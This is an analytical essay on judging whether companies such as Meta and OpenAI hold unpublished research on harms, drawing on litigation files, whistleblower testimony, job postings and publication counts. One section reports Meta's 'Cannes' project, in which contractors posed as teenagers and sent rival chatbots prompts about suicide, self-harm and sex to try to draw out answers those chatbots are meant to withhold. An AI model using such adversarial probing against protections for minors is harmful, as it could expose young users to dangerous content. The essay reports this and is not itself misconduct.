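Stone answered the lawsuit in a series of posts quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). According to Stone, the pilot found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. The team had designed the study to overcome such "expectation effects" and ran the pilot to test the design. The design failed, Stone wrote, "and that is the reason this study did not continue." Fast Company adds that Stone attributed the company's disappointment to this failure, not to the results.

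The objection is serious. Participants know that they have left Facebook, and there is no placebo version. Someone who has read for years that Facebook is harmful expects to feel better without it, and may report feeling better whether or not anything has changed. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because it shows that stopping changed people's answers but not whether the app or their beliefs about it caused the change. Academic deactivation experiments, including one listed by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, have also found small improvements in mood.

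An expectation effect is a reason to doubt the size of a result, which was Clegg's point, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero. Stone's account can also be checked. If the team asked participants about their beliefs beforehand and only those who distrusted Facebook improved, Meta's files should contain that comparison, and if they don't, Stone's explanation was a guess.

Mercury was a stopped study that left Meta with partial results. Why the company withheld them is harder to establish. Staff gave the methodological reason at the time, so Stone did not invent it five years later. But the decision came after an unwelcome result, and Meta could have published the pilot with its limitations or tried a better design. In the most quoted line in the file, an employee worries about what would happen "if the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak", and compares this to tobacco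 companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Because the sentence is conditional, it shows that the employee thought Meta might not publish and that this would look terrible, but not that anybody had decided against publishing.

### Figures that Meta published and figures that it kept

Outsiders can test a methodological excuse by checking how the company treated equally imperfect research with more welcome results. In 2018, Meta researchers surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users about "problematic use", which roughly means feeling unable to control one's use of Facebook and suffering for it, and matched the answers with a month of data on each person's activity on the site. They found mild problems in 55% of users and severe problems in 3.1%. These results reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer. In published research, Meta put problematic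 use at 3.1% "as an upper bound".

A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with questions revised to match standard mental health scales, produced a figure of 12.5%. The districts' lawyers say Meta never disclosed that result.

Some of the difference comes from definitions. One internal definition counted only people who felt out of control or guilty "very often" or "all the time", and whose sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity suffered just as often. That would exclude most mild cases, so leaving out the 55% is defensible. Calling 3.1% an upper bound became much harder to defend once a larger survey had produced a figure four times as high. Both surveys relied on self-reports, which bad press could have biased as easily as it biased Mercury's. Meta published the low figure despite this weakness. That choice is better evidence about motive than anything in the Mercury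 documents, although it is only one comparison.

Another pair of figures looks worse than it is. Meta publicly estimated that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. In an internal survey of nearly 250,000 people in 2021, 6.7% of respondents said they had come across such content in the previous week. The lawyers call the public statistic misleading, but both figures could be right. If 0.05% of the posts that people see break the rules, and each post carries the same independent risk, then someone who sees 140 posts in a week has a chance of about 6.8% of meeting at least one:

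*1 − 0.9995¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.068*

The figures measure different things, and Meta published the one that sounds reassuring, though a parent would probably care more about the other. A company can suppress a finding this way without publishing anything false. Readers of the public report could not have known the survey existed.

### What Meta told the Senate

In December 2020, about three months after the date on the pilot slides, Meta answered written questions from the US Senate. According to Insurance Journal, Meta replied that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The questions the lawyers reproduce were narrower. Senators asked whether the company could determine if greater use of its platform by teenage girls had "any correlation" with increased signs of depression, and then asked the same about anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both.

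A correlation is much easier to find than a cause, because it requires only measures of use and mood for the same people. Meta had combined logs and survey answers in this way in 2018. In the same month as the Senate answers, a member of Meta's core data science team wrote that higher Facebook use "is correlated with worse psychological states" and cited an experiment in which a month away from Facebook improved people's well-being.

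Neither that document nor the Mercury pilot was specifically about teenage girls. Meta had a 2019 survey of 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17, in which one in five said that the app made them feel worse about themselves. But the survey recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram, and did not compare heavy users with light ones. Perhaps nobody at Meta had calculated the correlation that the senators asked about. But the senators had asked whether Meta was *able* to find out, and with those logs and survey teams, it plainly was.

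The "No" was worse for outsiders than silence because it suggested that the risk was unstudied, when Meta had stopped an experiment and had a good deal of evidence on related questions. A better question would have been whether Meta had ever begun a study of how its products affect the mood of users of any age, and what happened to that study.

### Studies that never began

Mercury's researchers reached the pilot stage, but Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who worked on virtual reality at Meta, have described research that lawyers blocked before it began. They are among six current and former employees who gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Sattizahn and Savage also answered written questions after a Senate hearing on the allegations.

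In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn lists the instructions Meta's lawyers gave him when they reviewed his work. They barred some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have knowledge of the data. They allowed others only if he changed them to collect less incriminating data. They also barred certain analyses in case the results made the products look harmful. The first instruction leaves the company with no study, while the other two leave it with a study that looks complete from outside but could not have found the problem.

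*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* describes a narrower and clearer case. Savage was the only researcher on the virtual reality team who specialised in young people. Meta planned to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, and Savage asked to do research with children aged 10 to 12. The lawyer assigned to the work took several months to find a possible route to permission, and permission never came. Savage says Meta had researched the headset itself before lowering the age, but not whether the content was suitable for children.

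Lawyers also rejected a study of harms to children in virtual reality, calling such topics too "sensitive" or "risky". Savage turned instead to public app reviews, in which people described children being harmed.

If the documents bear this out, Meta deliberately avoided these studies because they might confirm harm that the reviews had given it reason to suspect. Meta denies that it banned research on children under 13 and says it consulted children and their parents when it designed accounts for the new age group. The consultation is compatible with what Savage says, because asking families about account design would not reveal what happens to children in a headset.

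Project Horton is a less clear case. Savage proposed it as a study of how Meta could establish its users' real ages. Meta approved the project but never carried it out. A spokeswoman told *The Washington Post* that research leaders had dropped it because Meta was already developing parental controls and a check that asked users to confirm their date of birth. Savage replies that the parental tools were already public when Meta approved Horton, so they could not have been a new reason to cancel it. That rebuts half of Meta's explanation, but the managers who made the decision might still have thought the birth-date check was a good enough substitute, even though, as Savage points out, users can easily lie.

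During an interview in Germany, a mother's elder son talked about how his younger brother, who was under 13, used a headset. Sattizahn says that the researchers learned of sexual harm to a child and that Meta erased the data because it was "too risky". Meta neither confirmed nor denied the events, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy laws, which require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent. Both researchers say that those laws did not apply, because the team had not interviewed the younger boy or recorded anything that identified him, and that the mother had consented anyway.

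Whoever is right about the law, the usual method of opening a company's files can't settle such questions once the evidence has been deleted. A court that later opened Meta's files would find nothing, just as it would if nobody had ever asked, and only the people in the room could say that someone had.

### "Almost 180 studies"

Stone responded to the virtual reality allegations by saying Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn says the six whistleblowers carried out many of them themselves. Savage observes that approved studies are not always completed, as Horton shows.

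The number of approved studies is good evidence that Meta had a working research programme, which makes neglect a less plausible explanation for any obvious gap. But it is almost no evidence about a particular gap. Meta could have approved 180 studies of harassment between adults and none of what happens to ten-year-olds. To answer Savage, Meta would need to say how many of the studies covered children under 13, how many of those it completed and what the researchers asked. The number also cannot refute the whistleblowers, who claim that lawyers steered Meta's safety research away from certain answers, not that Meta did none.

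### Lawyers in the research process

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. It covers the communication but not the facts it discusses, so a company can't make a survey result privileged just by sending it to a lawyer. But when lawyers comment on every draft, the company can claim privilege over the drafts and comments, which are often the documents that would show why a finding disappeared.

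Sattizahn says that after Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked internal research in 2021, lawyers reviewed and edited the results in almost every report he wrote. He also says lawyers warned researchers to follow their advice to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves. Meta says lawyers give advice, never edit results and do not decide which studies go ahead. It also says there is nothing controversial about lawyers explaining legal privilege to researchers.

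Savage answered that research managers repeatedly told the team to defer to the legal department, which may explain why the two sides differ so completely. A lawyer's suggestion would then have had the force of an order, even if the decision formally belonged to someone else. Successive drafts of the reports, with the lawyers' changes marked, would settle much of this argument, but they are also the documents most likely to be privileged.

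In October 2025, a judge hearing the District of Columbia's separate lawsuit against Meta ruled that the company could not use privilege to withhold certain communications between its lawyers and researchers. The judge applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. The ruling determines which documents the District may see and is not a verdict on whether Meta defrauded anyone.

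A privilege claim can also establish that a study existed, though not what it found. In US federal courts, a party that withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim. The description might show, for example, that a researcher sent a lawyer a draft report on a given date.

### Zuckerberg considers doing less research

On 15 September 2021, soon after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Meta's research into Instagram and teenage girls, Zuckerberg emailed Sandberg and Clegg about whether such research was worth doing. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes the email at length. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," he wrote. He said Apple had left responsibility to its users and so avoided creating "a staff or plethora of studies examining the tradeoffs", and that this had worked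 "surprisingly well". He also complained that Meta drew more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, which made the problem look bigger on its platforms.

*Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked his senior managers that month whether Meta should stop researching harm to users' mental health. The options under discussion were to centralise, outsource or disband the research.

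Meta did not disband it. In 2022 its researchers surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians. Of those in the US, 85% thought social media could be addictive. In 2023 the researchers began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. More than a third reported low attentiveness on Instagram, the researchers' term for habitual or unintended use. A separate survey that year covered 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries.

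The school-year study went ahead only after a "senior leadership-level legal escalation". One employee objected to giving it a catchy acronym because that would make it sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". The districts' lawyers say Meta has not disclosed the results of either 2023 study. According to an internal document about the new rules, Meta had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of conducting and sharing sensitive research. Savage says a company lawyer described the rules' purpose as reducing risk to Meta, while the company says it wanted accurate research that would inform its products.

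The email shows that the chief executive saw ignorance as a possible advantage. This makes avoidance a more credible explanation when a later study did not go ahead, although the email doesn't show that Meta avoided any particular study. Outsiders could not use this evidence at the time because the email became public only years later, through litigation.

Zuckerberg was also an outsider when he wrote about Apple. He ran a rival company and had a professional interest in what Apple had studied, but he had no access to its files and could only guess from what he could see. He knew of no content moderators, no way to report abuse in iMessage and no studies, and he hedged with "doesn't seem to" and "as far as I understand". Apple might have had research that it kept to itself.

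### The catalogue of 31 studies

In January 2026, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues launched Meta's Internal Research, a website that gathers what is publicly known about 31 studies Meta conducted between 2018 and 2024. They announced it in *Mountains of Evidence*, published in Haidt's newsletter, After Babel. Descriptions of the studies had been scattered across Haugen's screenshots and legal briefs that often run to hundreds of pages. The website sorts the studies by type of evidence, including correlational studies, experiments and Meta's own reviews of academic literature.

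A study had to pass several filters to be included. Haugen had to think it worth copying, or lawyers suing Meta had to find it and decide that it helped their case. The compilers then kept the studies that bore on whether social media is safe for adolescents. They have a firm view on that question and support raising the minimum age for accounts to 16. A study that found no harm could easily have dropped out at any of these stages, and so could one that Meta protected with legal privilege. The collection also can't include studies that nobody ran.

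Stone says that Meta approved almost 180 safety and well-being studies in virtual reality alone within a few years. That number isn't directly comparable to the catalogue's 31 studies over seven years, because some approved studies never ran and the catalogue is mainly about social media. Even so, the catalogue probably covers a small part of what Meta's researchers produced.

Each entry in the catalogue is good evidence that a particular study existed, however partisan the person who found it, but the catalogue is much weaker evidence of what Meta's research shows as a whole. After Babel reports that Meta's findings are highly consistent with those of academic researchers and treats this as a reason for greater confidence. But if leakers and litigants mostly pick out studies that found harm, those studies will agree with other research that found harm, whatever the rest of Meta's files contain.

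Retellings can also change details. After Babel describes Mercury as a randomised trial that asked users to deactivate both apps for a month. That was the plan, but the result After Babel quotes came from people who gave up Facebook for a week.

### What outsiders could have known

Some relevant signs were public before the files opened.

| Sign visible at the time | What it suggested | What the records show |
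|---|---|---|
| In November 2017, two former Facebook executives said publicly that its design exploited users psychologically | People who knew the company suspected harm | Earlier that year an intern had surveyed 1,300 users and estimated that "nearly 200k people" could be called addicted |
| Meta published an estimate of problematic use | Meta was measuring the problem | Meta also had a later and much higher estimate |
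| Meta answered "No" to the Senate in December 2020 | Nobody had studied the question | Meta had stopped an experiment on mood, and staff had written about correlations among users in general |
| App reviews described children coming to harm in virtual reality | The risk was real and easy to notice | Savage says that lawyers refused a study of it |

The two executives' remarks had little to do with the intern's survey, though they look impressive beside it. Chamath Palihapitiya had left the company in 2011, six years before the survey. He would presumably have said the same thing if the intern had never run it, so his remarks were almost no evidence that a study existed.

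The published estimate was more useful. It showed that Meta had the people, data and methods to study how its products affected users. A careful reader could have concluded that Meta probably had more unpublished work, but not which questions that work covered. Haidt had even met members of Meta's research team in January 2020, when the Mercury design already existed, and shared his concerns about Instagram's effect on girls. An outsider who knows that a company employs psychologists has more reason to think it has studied mood, but can't tell from that whether it stopped an experiment after the pilot.

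Meta's answer to the Senate pointed outsiders to the wrong conclusion. Most people would expect a company that had studied a risk to answer guardedly, but Meta's reply suggests that such a company can give the same "No" as one with no study if the question is narrow enough. A flat denial should therefore only slightly change an outsider's estimate of whether a study exists.

The app reviews were good evidence that children were at risk, but they were nearly useless for telling whether Meta had studied that risk. Users would have written the same reviews if Meta had commissioned studies and suppressed them.

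Together, the signs would have justified a suspicion that Meta knew more about its users' well-being than it had published. But outsiders could not have used them to tell whether Meta had withheld a study like Mercury or nobody had thought of doing one, or whether the gap in research on children in virtual reality came from refusals or from withheld results. The best chance of discovering Mercury was through people outside the company who had seen part of it. Nielsen had a contract for the work, and the pilot participants knew that a researcher had asked them to stay off Facebook for a week.

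## Job postings, hiring and recruitment for studies

A company that wants to study a risk often needs people from outside, so it advertises a job, hires a researcher, pays contractors or recruits participants, as Meta did with Nielsen for Project Mercury. These steps leave traces before there is any result to publish or withhold. Job advertisements are the easiest traces to collect because companies publish them, but they are also the weakest evidence that the company found anything.

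### From an advertisement to a missing paper

In the usual argument, a company advertises for someone to work on a named risk, hires someone, and then publishes nothing on that risk in the time a normal study would take. The outsider concludes that the company is holding back a result.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company advertises a post on a named risk | It intended to put someone to work on the risk | Whether it hired anyone |
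| It hires someone | It had the capacity to study the risk | Whether that person did the advertised work |
| A normal publication delay passes | A study could have finished by now | Whether one ever began |
| Nothing appears | The company has published no result | Whether it has one, and why it kept it back |

Some statistical evidence links job postings to hiring. Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues (2019), in *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, treat postings as disclosures that companies make outside their usual channel to investors. In a passage quoted in LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data*, they report that companies whose postings increase tend to grow their staff faster over the following year. This is an average across companies, so it is weak evidence about any single posting. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings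 reveal about their plans?*, warn that one "Research Engineer" listing might produce one hire, ten or none.

Small doubts about each step from advertisement to result add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies fill 80% of such posts, that 70% of the people they hire work on the advertised risk, and that 60% of those reach a result within the waiting period. The chance that an advertisement leads to a result is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. If companies publish half of these results, 100 advertisements lead to about 17 published results, 17 withheld results and 66 cases with no result. Of the 83 advertisements with no published result, only 17, or about 20%, led to a result that the company withheld.

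The 20% rises to 27% if the outsider confirms the hire, and to 43% if the outsider also learns that the new employee worked on the risk. These figures cover only the new employee's research, not any studies by existing staff. They also count every unpublished result, whatever the company's reason for not publishing it.

### What accountants' job advertisements reveal

Accounting researchers have compared thousands of job advertisements with problems inside the companies that posted them. They can check their inferences because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American public companies to disclose material weaknesses in their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors out of the accounts. No comparable record exists of the risks AI companies have studied privately.

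*Do Internal Control Weaknesses Affect Firms' Demand for Accounting Skills?* (Gao, Merkley and colleagues, 2023) uses US job postings to examine how companies respond to weaknesses in their internal controls. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, companies that disclosed a weakness then posted significantly more jobs listing accounting skills, including jobs for people other than accountants. The increase was larger when the weakness was severe or concerned personnel, and when the company had more money. Companies that emphasized these skills more were also more likely to fix the weakness.

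The disclosure in this study came before the advertisements, so the study does not prove that advertisements expose hidden problems. Someone reading them would have learned that a company was responding to a problem that was already public. Hiring of internal auditors follows the same order. Ege's *The demand for internal auditors in response to accounting and operational failures* reports that demand for them rose by 11.5% on average after companies' failures came to light. The paper used 49,000 postings from 2010 to 2019, according to Accounting Today's *Companies seek internal auditors when they get in trouble*.

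Slow hiring is one sign that can appear before the disclosure. Hann, Yang and Zheng (2023), in a preliminary draft of *The Price of an Accountant Shortage*, measured how long 14,477 accounting advertisements from 2,928 public companies stayed open between 2008 and 2022. When a company's vacancies stayed open about 25 days longer than average, it was 8% to 10% more likely to have a material weakness in the following year. Slow hiring was not associated with weaknesses in the year before the advertisement or two years after it, and slow hiring of IT staff had no significant relationship with weaknesses.

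These checks make coincidence less likely, but the effect is small. If the increase is relative, as such figures usually are, a company's chance of a weakness would rise from 10% to about 11%. The draft also suggests that the shortage of accountants helps cause the weakness, so a long vacancy predicts a problem more than it reveals an existing one. For AI companies, the closest parallel is a safety research post that stays open for months, which suggests that nobody is doing the work and that the risk is unstudied.

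Research by Yi Cao, Nick Seybert and Chi Wan comes closest to detecting something that a company would rather hide. George Mason University's *Clues to accounting fraud are hiding in plain sight* (2025) describes how they used a language model to sort the wording of more than 40,000 advertisements for accounting jobs from 2009 to 2022 into "rule-bender" phrases, such as "think out of the box", and "rule-follower" phrases, such as "enforce compliance". Companies that used rule-bender language were more likely to show signs of manipulated earnings, such as unusual accounting adjustments.

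The researchers inferred the manipulation from statistical signs and did not check whom the companies hired. Companies also use this wording for innocent reasons. *Seductive Language for Narcissists in Job Postings*, by Gay, Jackson and Seybert, reports experiments in which professional recruiters preferred rule-bender terms for fast-growing, innovative companies, a description that fits every leading AI developer. The recruiters also preferred these terms when aggressive reporting would benefit the company, so the wording has some value as a signal, but someone would have to test it again on AI companies before relying on it.

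### Hires at OpenAI and what followed

On 27 December 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness to lead the team that assesses and mitigates the most severe risks of its models. The job paid $555,000 plus equity. Altman named users' mental health and cybersecurity among the risks (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*).

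On mental health, this advertisement resembles those in the accounting studies because it came after the problem was public. OpenAI had published estimates of psychosis, mania and suicidal planning among its users two months earlier, and families had already sued the company. Altman's wording is a little more informative about misuse of the models' capabilities. He wrote that OpenAI had a strong foundation for measuring capabilities but needed "more nuanced understanding and measurement" of how people could abuse them, which is mild evidence that some of the finer measurements did not yet exist.

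OpenAI filled the post in 38 days. On 3 February 2026, Altman announced that the company had hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. By then OpenAI had already disclosed that a new coding model had a "high" cybersecurity risk rating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The company could evaluate models and publish ratings before Scandinaro arrived, so the date of the appointment is a poor guide to when the team's research began.

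OpenAI's economic research is a better comparison because it led to open publication. On 22 October 2024, OpenAI (2024) named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji its first chief economist, to lead research on growth, jobs and longer-term labour market trends. OpenAI published the first analysis nine months later, on 22 July 2025, calling it a "first look" at how its tools had raised productivity (OpenAI, 2025).

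OpenAI took longer to publish research on the risk that AI will replace workers. The July announcement emphasised benefits, such as teachers saving nearly six hours a week, but it also launched a 12-month collaboration with two outside economists to develop ways of measuring AI's effect on jobs. In April 2026, 18 months after the appointment, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they faced automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. That autumn, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released data that outside researchers can analyse, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, examined how demand for freelance work was shifting.

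An outsider who had allowed only six months would have wrongly concluded that this appointment led to no research on job losses. With a one-year limit, the answer would depend on whether a note about productivity counts as such research. The good news appeared before the analysis of automation risk. That order could reflect a preference for publishing good news, but a model of 921 occupations also probably takes longer to produce than a first look at time savings, and a single case can't show which explanation is right.

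The nine-month figure is uncertain because OpenAI already had economic researchers in its AGI Readiness team when it appointed Chatterji (Fortune, 2024), so some of the work may have begun earlier. A run of publications also does not prove that a team has published everything it found. The releases show what an economic study at OpenAI looks like when the company is willing to publish it, and roughly how long one can take.

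Staff also change roles. OpenAI's previous head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, moved in 2024 to a role on AI reasoning, with safety only a related part of the job. Preparedness research was then someone else's responsibility, so outsiders could no longer expect it from Madry.

Some advertised research may never have been meant for publication. In October 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, to prepare for AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. The duties included experiments on how badly models misbehave, monitoring tools for models in use, and tracking how far AI could replace technical staff. The tracking was meant to guide OpenAI's own investments in alignment and security. The advertisement mentions "external-facing communications", but an employee could do most of the job well without publishing anything.

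### Contractors and study participants

People who run a study or take part in one can give much stronger evidence that it existed, because by the time a company recruits them, someone has chosen a question and a method.

*Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) was among the June 2026 reports on a Meta project that *WIRED* had uncovered. The contracting firm Covalen managed the project, which was codenamed Cannes. Hundreds of contractors set up accounts with birthdates that made the users appear under 18, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. They sent prompts and images to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active in April 2026.

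*WIRED* examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts from contractors who were trying to get chatbots to give answers they are supposed to withhold. Hundreds of the prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, hundreds more eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. In one, a contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills.

Meta did not deny the work. It called such testing "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it didn't use tests of competitors to train its own models. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, saw some of the prompts. She disagreed that a long project with fake children's accounts was standard, and worried that safety could become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". The three rivals had not known about the tests, which their terms of service prohibit.

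The same spreadsheet could help Meta both protect teenagers on its own service and learn how its competitors' products behave, although The Next Web treats these as two readings that cannot both be true.

The case is about as strong as outside evidence gets that Meta had gathered data on a risk, since it is hard to see how such spreadsheets could exist otherwise. It is weaker evidence that Meta had a finding. A Covalen document described the results as "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance", so somebody evidently meant to analyse them. But The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* notes that the documents do not reveal what Meta did with the data. If nobody scored the replies, Meta had a large collection of transcripts but no answer. The accounts also concern rivals' chatbots. The phrase "model comparison" may mean that Meta tried similar prompts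 on its own chatbots, but it is not evidence of what the results were.

These accounts show no sign that anyone at Meta suppressed a result. Publishing the comparison would have meant admitting that Meta had broken its rivals' terms of service, which is enough reason to keep it private even if Meta's own chatbot had done best. Contractors could not establish the motive either, because people who paste replies into a spreadsheet rarely know how it will be used. One feared that the project was taking rivals' data for use in Meta's systems, which Meta denies.

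Although hundreds of people took part in the project, the press didn't report on it until about ten months after the August round ended. An outsider who hears nothing from contractors therefore can't safely assume that a company has run no tests.

Study participants know less than contractors. Someone who joins a survey panel may keep the invitation, which can establish the date, the questions and, if the survey firm named its client, the company behind them. A participant in the Mercury pilot could have described a week without Facebook, but would not have known the average effect on participants' moods or that Meta had cancelled the longer experiment. Several participants who independently describe the same questions could show that a study was large, but they would not know its results.

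### A method that other researchers could repeat

Collecting striking advertisements and then looking for missing papers invites cherry-picking. A fairer test would fix its rules before anyone looks at the outcomes:

1. **Archive the advertisements.** Save the full text of each company's careers page at least once a month. OpenAI filled the preparedness post in 38 days, so quarterly copies could have missed it. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, took a dated snapshot of six companies' postings and set out rules for coding them, which other researchers could adapt. The archive of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours could fill some gaps. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, its job board listed an average of 105 AI-related roles a month in 2024.
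2. **Code each duty by risk and type of work.** Indeed Hiring Lab analysed the words around mentions of AI to separate jobs that involve building it from those that merely mention it, and put each posting in exactly one category. A post like OpenAI's self-improvement role needs several codes, because it combines experiments with work on products. Two people should code the text independently, without knowing what the company later published.
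3. **Confirm the hire.** *Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality* used LinkedIn data to follow individual auditors over time. The same approach could show whether an AI company filled a post and whether the researcher later changed teams, though not everyone keeps a profile up to date.
4. **Set the waiting period in advance.** Base it on how long comparable hires took to publish, and include those who have not published yet. If the sample contains only people who have already published, the slow ones drop out and the normal delay looks too short.
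5. **Match hires to publications.** Decide beforehand whether a blog post, a dataset or a safety report released with a model counts, and which question it must answer.
6. **Compare across topics and companies.** A company that publishes little about anything is probably just secretive, so the informative comparison is between its research on harms and its other research.

Most of the evidence would come from the last step. Suppose that, within 18 months, only 6 of 20 people one company hired to study harms have published, compared with 14 of 20 it hired for other research. At its rivals, 12 of 20 harm researchers and 13 of 20 other researchers have published. The rivals' figures are nearly equal, so the gap can't be because harm research is slower everywhere, and something about it is different at the first company. The company might be suppressing their findings, but it might also have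 moved those people to product work or assigned them questions that it keeps secret for security reasons.

Another problem is that a company may paste the same boilerplate sentence about safety into every advertisement. Ham, Hann and colleagues (2024) propose a test for boilerplate in accounting advertisements in *Auditor Skill Demands and Audit Quality*. If advertisements are boilerplate, the firm or office that posted them should predict nearly all of the variation in the skills they request. If an AI company posts 500 advertisements, a risk mentioned in two of them is more informative than one mentioned in all of them.

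### When there are no advertisements

A lack of job postings can be informative when the work requires specialists whom the company would have to recruit. Designing a chip, for example, takes many engineers with unusual skills. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 open roles related to custom chips at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, which indeed had no chip programme of its own at the time.

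A company can often study a product's risks without hiring anyone. An existing data analyst can count distressed users if given a definition of distress and access to the logs. Lindsay found in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* that OpenAI had an alignment team but no public openings on it. Anyone who relied on the careers page could have wrongly concluded that the team did not exist.

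Another organisation may also do the work. Covalen, not Meta, managed the contractors on Cannes. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people to label and produce training data, and observed that other laboratories outsource such work or make the hiring less visible. In December 2025, OpenAI announced grants for outside research on AI and mental health. Such grants can produce a study without the company hiring anyone.

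Some companies may leave a subject out of their job advertisements because it matters to them. In research described by George Mason University (2024), companies whose patents built on existing knowledge disclosed much more in job advertisements than companies whose patents explored new directions. The researchers speculate that the second group had too much to lose by revealing its plans. An AI company that feared a risk might be just as discreet, recruiting through personal contacts or advertising for a general "research scientist". So for most risks of harm to users, a careers page that never mentions the risk should hardly change an outsider's estimate of whether the company has studied it.

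## Publication records and what changes when researchers join or leave

Papers are easier to track than hiring because companies release them with dates and authors' names. Outsiders can look for topics on which a company has published nothing, or for changes in what it publishes when a researcher joins or leaves. Both methods measure what the company released, which may differ a great deal from what its staff studied.

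### Topics with almost no papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers split the credit in proportion to each institution's share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

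Only 67 of the company papers, or 4%, dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-stakes, such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and copyright. The universities' share was 6%. Both percentages are of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. Six company papers covered behavioural topics such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. OpenAI and MIT later covered some of this in their study of heavy users.

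| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Strauss and colleagues think that commercial incentives and a preoccupation with speculative future dangers explain the gaps. The comparison with universities gives this mixed support. Universities devoted about three times as large a share of their papers to misinformation as companies did. But companies devoted twice as large a share to accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors that reflect badly on their products. The shares for behaviour were about the same. That doesn't rule out commercial incentives, because companies can see their users' conversations and universities can't, so one might expect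 companies to publish more. With only six papers, though, one or two more or fewer would change the comparison.

### How researchers count the papers

Strauss and colleagues used keywords and models to select and classify the 9,439 papers, rather than reading them all. They first kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "risk", which removed about half. An OpenAI language model then filtered out about two-thirds of the rest as not really about safety and reliability. Finally, a model put each of the remaining 1,178 papers into only one of eight categories. As a result, several papers on sycophancy ended up under alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. The figures in the table come from a separate keyword search, which also found those papers.

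A keyword search can miss relevant papers. The behavioural list included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy", but not "loneliness", "companionship" or "dependence". A paper about people who fall in love with chatbots would count only if its title or abstract contained one of the listed words. The sample also left out system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, even though companies acknowledge the risk of persuasion in them. The main database held no Anthropic papers, so the researchers gathered them from the company's website. They did not do the same for Meta, and probably undercounted its research.

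An incomplete search can create an apparent trend. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke (2026) had a model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The share of Anthropic's output that concerned safety seemed to fall steadily. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment website, which Finke's program had not searched, and Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. The decline might remain after the correction, but an outsider who had taken it as a sign of suppression would have been relying on incomplete data.

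*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a larger and newer count, used a model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It found 2,328 safety papers, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only three were about biological risks and nine about control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do. But much safety research appears as preprints, reports and blog posts, which a conference count misses.

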